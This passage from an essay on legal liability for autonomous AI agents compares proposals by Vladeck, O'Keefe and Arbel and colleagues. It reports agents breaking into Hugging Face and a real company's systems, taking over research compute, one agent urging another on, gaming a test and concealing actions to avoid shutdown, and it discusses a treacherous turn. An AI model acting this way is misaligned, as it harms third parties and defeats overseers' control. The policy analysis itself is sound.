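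The scheme is useful because it separates the cases where liability can work from those where it can't. The owner of a "dog" agent can respond to the threat of damages, but a "wolf" agent has no owner, so it falls to public authorities and hosting companies to find and stop it.

Farrar's article presents the July attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario. That seems wrong under the scheme's own test. Nobody controlled the agents for some days, but OpenAI was accountable for them and could pay, so they were escaped pit bulls rather than wolves. The confusion arises because "wild" can mean either that nobody controls an agent or that nobody is accountable for it, and one can be true without the other.

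Most ownerless agents would start out with an owner. If owners stopped being responsible whenever they lost control of an agent, the worst owners would benefit most. Responsibility should therefore stay with whoever launched the agent, as it stays with the keeper of an escaped animal under the Animals Act, and an agent should count as ownerless only when nobody can find that person. Classifying agents by risk has a separate problem, because a bicycle shop's agent would seem low-risk until it broke into a server.

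### Machines without principals

In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), an article about driverless cars, Georgetown University law professor David Vladeck argued that existing law can handle machines that people use as instruments, because some person or company is directing them. But a fully autonomous machine would act on its own judgement, and when it hurt someone, there might be no defect to prove and no careless human to blame.

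Vladeck proposed strict liability for the companies behind the machine, without proof of fault or defect. Where several companies had built it, he suggested treating them as a common enterprise, so that the victim would not have to work out which one was responsible. His main arguments were that victims deserve compensation, that manufacturers can spread the cost through their prices, and that a predictable rule avoids expensive litigation. He also considered treating the car as a legal person that would have to carry insurance.

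A machine without a principal, in his sense, still has makers who can pay. A further argument is that human liability eventually runs out. Damages change behaviour only if someone who expects to pay them can affect what happens, and the principal of an agent that is out of control usually can't. The principal can act before losing control, but even perfect care may leave some risk, and the principal may be too poor to care about most of it. An escaped agent may also go on acting after its principal has gone bankrupt or died. At that point no human is left for the law to influence, so the only way to prevent harm is through how developers build the agent or what the agent itself stands to gain or lose.

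### Building agents that obey the law

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 4*, argues for relying on how developers build agents. He reasons that an agent trying to benefit its principal should count the principal's liability as a cost, and so avoid harming people. But it can also lower that cost by preventing anyone from detecting or tracing the harm. O'Keefe thinks a capable agent may often, perhaps usually, prefer evasion when obeying the rules would make it less useful to its principal.

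In the hospital example used to model concealment, the company had to decide to hide and pay $500 a year to do it. But a loyal and capable agent might hide on its own initiative, at almost no cost, on behalf of an owner who had never thought of it. Making the owner liable could then make the agent harder to trace without making it safer.

O'Keefe also points out that a human employee who hurts someone can be sued personally, even when the employer is liable too. If only the principal of an AI agent is liable, the software faces fewer constraints than a person doing the same job.

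O'Keefe regards another argument as decisive. To estimate what its principal might owe, an agent has to work out whether an action would break the law. An agent that can do this might as well refuse the illegal action, with no need to estimate the odds of a lawsuit. Hiding can reduce the chance that the agent's principal has to pay, but it does not make an illegal act legal. He concludes that requiring agents to follow the law directly is simpler and prevents evasion.

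The argument is convincing for liability that works through the agent's own calculations. But liability also works through the principal, who can restrict even an agent that knows nothing about law. If the bicycle shop's owner deletes the old passwords from his mailbox because he fears a lawsuit, the agent can't use them. O'Keefe accepts that giving principals a reason to constrain their agents seems important, though he thinks direct law-following will do better.

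It is unclear whether developers can build such agents. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that being able to recognise wrongdoing is not enough. OpenAI published reasoning in which one of its agents wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." The agent paused, but another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI cites the exchange as an example of agents adopting goals from one another.

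The oldest of the Anthropic models involved recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, and continued the attack each time. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. If the pattern holds, training can produce something like the behaviour O'Keefe wants, but it would not protect anyone from open-weight models whose users had removed that training.

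The agents in these incidents were not the loyal kind that O'Keefe starts from. OpenAI concluded that its agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test, and some kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the answer because they wrongly believed that the grading required more. An agent like that does not take its owner's liability into account. According to LaCasse, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warned at a Senate hearing in September that future agents might conceal their actions to avoid being caught or shut down. Such agents would evade detection for their own purposes, regardless of their owner's wealth.

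O'Keefe's proposal and developer liability complement each other fairly well. Law-following agents require research and testing, and a developer that is liable for its agents' break-ins has a reason to pay for that work. Without liability, a developer might still do it to please customers, but customers rarely suffer when an agent harms a stranger.

### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose giving AI agents something of their own to lose. They expect agents to cause harm that no human ordered or knew about, and to keep doing so as people watch them less closely. They argue that an agent would refrain from harming people to further its goals if the law's response would set those goals back more than the harm advanced them.

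To punish an agent, the law has to identify it. Thin identity only links an agent to a human principal. Arbel and colleagues use "thick identity" for the separate task of distinguishing AI actors that each have stable and coherent goals. In their story of the household assistant, the original and its seventeen copies might count as one actor or eighteen. If a court penalised the wrong one, the actor that caused the harm would have no reason to change.

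Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which works as follows:

1. The law creates a company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.
2. The company has a digital certificate, and the law recognises an action as the company's only if the action carries that certificate.
3. The human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs.
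4. When the company harms someone, it pays damages from its own assets.

Every certified action can be traced to an identifiable human owner, which provides thin identity. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, a standard close to negligence.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge without anyone assigning it. An AI needs resources for almost any goal, above all computing power, without which it can't run. If AIs can hold resources only through A-corps, an AI manager has a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might spend the money on something else. Managers would audit their subordinates and test new copies before trusting them. Companies that did this badly would run out of money and disappear. Over time, the surviving companies would behave like single actors with consistent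 goals.

If the dental practice wins damages from an A-corp whose agent deleted the practice's appointment book, the company has several thousand dollars less to spend on computing. Its manager then has a reason to prevent another break-in, even if it does not care about the law or the dentists. That reason would remain after the human owner had lost control, gone bankrupt or died, when no rule aimed at humans could provide one.

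One objection is that the scheme treats software as a person. Arbel and colleagues reply that their reasoning is practical and does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. They assume only that capable agents pursue goals and will avoid penalties that obstruct them. Experiments by Okamoto and colleagues give this assumption limited support, since only some models responded to the expected fine. Those fines would have fallen on a simulated employer rather than on the model's own funds.

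A harder objection is that an AI manager with bad goals might obey the law while its company was small, build up money and computing power, and break the law once it was strong enough to ignore penalties. Arbel and colleagues call this a treacherous turn. They accept that AIs often develop bad goals and that nobody may ever solve this problem. They argue that the law needs to give AIs incentives because of this gap between what humans want and what AIs do. This is a good argument against waiting for perfectly reliable AI. It is a weaker argument for letting AIs with bad goals have bank accounts, because a fine deters a company only while the company needs something that the law can take away.

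They also consider whether AI-run companies could gradually take economic power away from people. Human ownership is a partial safeguard, because the profits belong to people. But an owner who collects the profits and leaves every decision to the AI manager already has little control over the company.

The industrial evidence also suggests that an A-corp with almost no assets would be an attractive place to put dangerous work if owners were liable only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Neither its AI manager nor its owner would have much to lose. To prevent this, lawmakers would need to require minimum assets or insurance, which would have the side effects for small businesses described earlier.

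The certificate also does little for strangers such as the dental practice, because an agent that logs in with a stolen password doesn't need to show one. Arbel and colleagues recognise that voluntary adoption of A-corps would not be enough, and consider making them mandatory.

Making A-corps mandatory would not reach an agent that had already escaped. Such an agent might get its computing power by breaking into other people's machines, as the agents at OpenAI did when they took over parts of the company's research network. It would own nothing that a court could seize. The requirement could restrain it only if enough hosts and payment companies refused to serve AIs without a certificate, and if computer owners kept it from stealing computing power.
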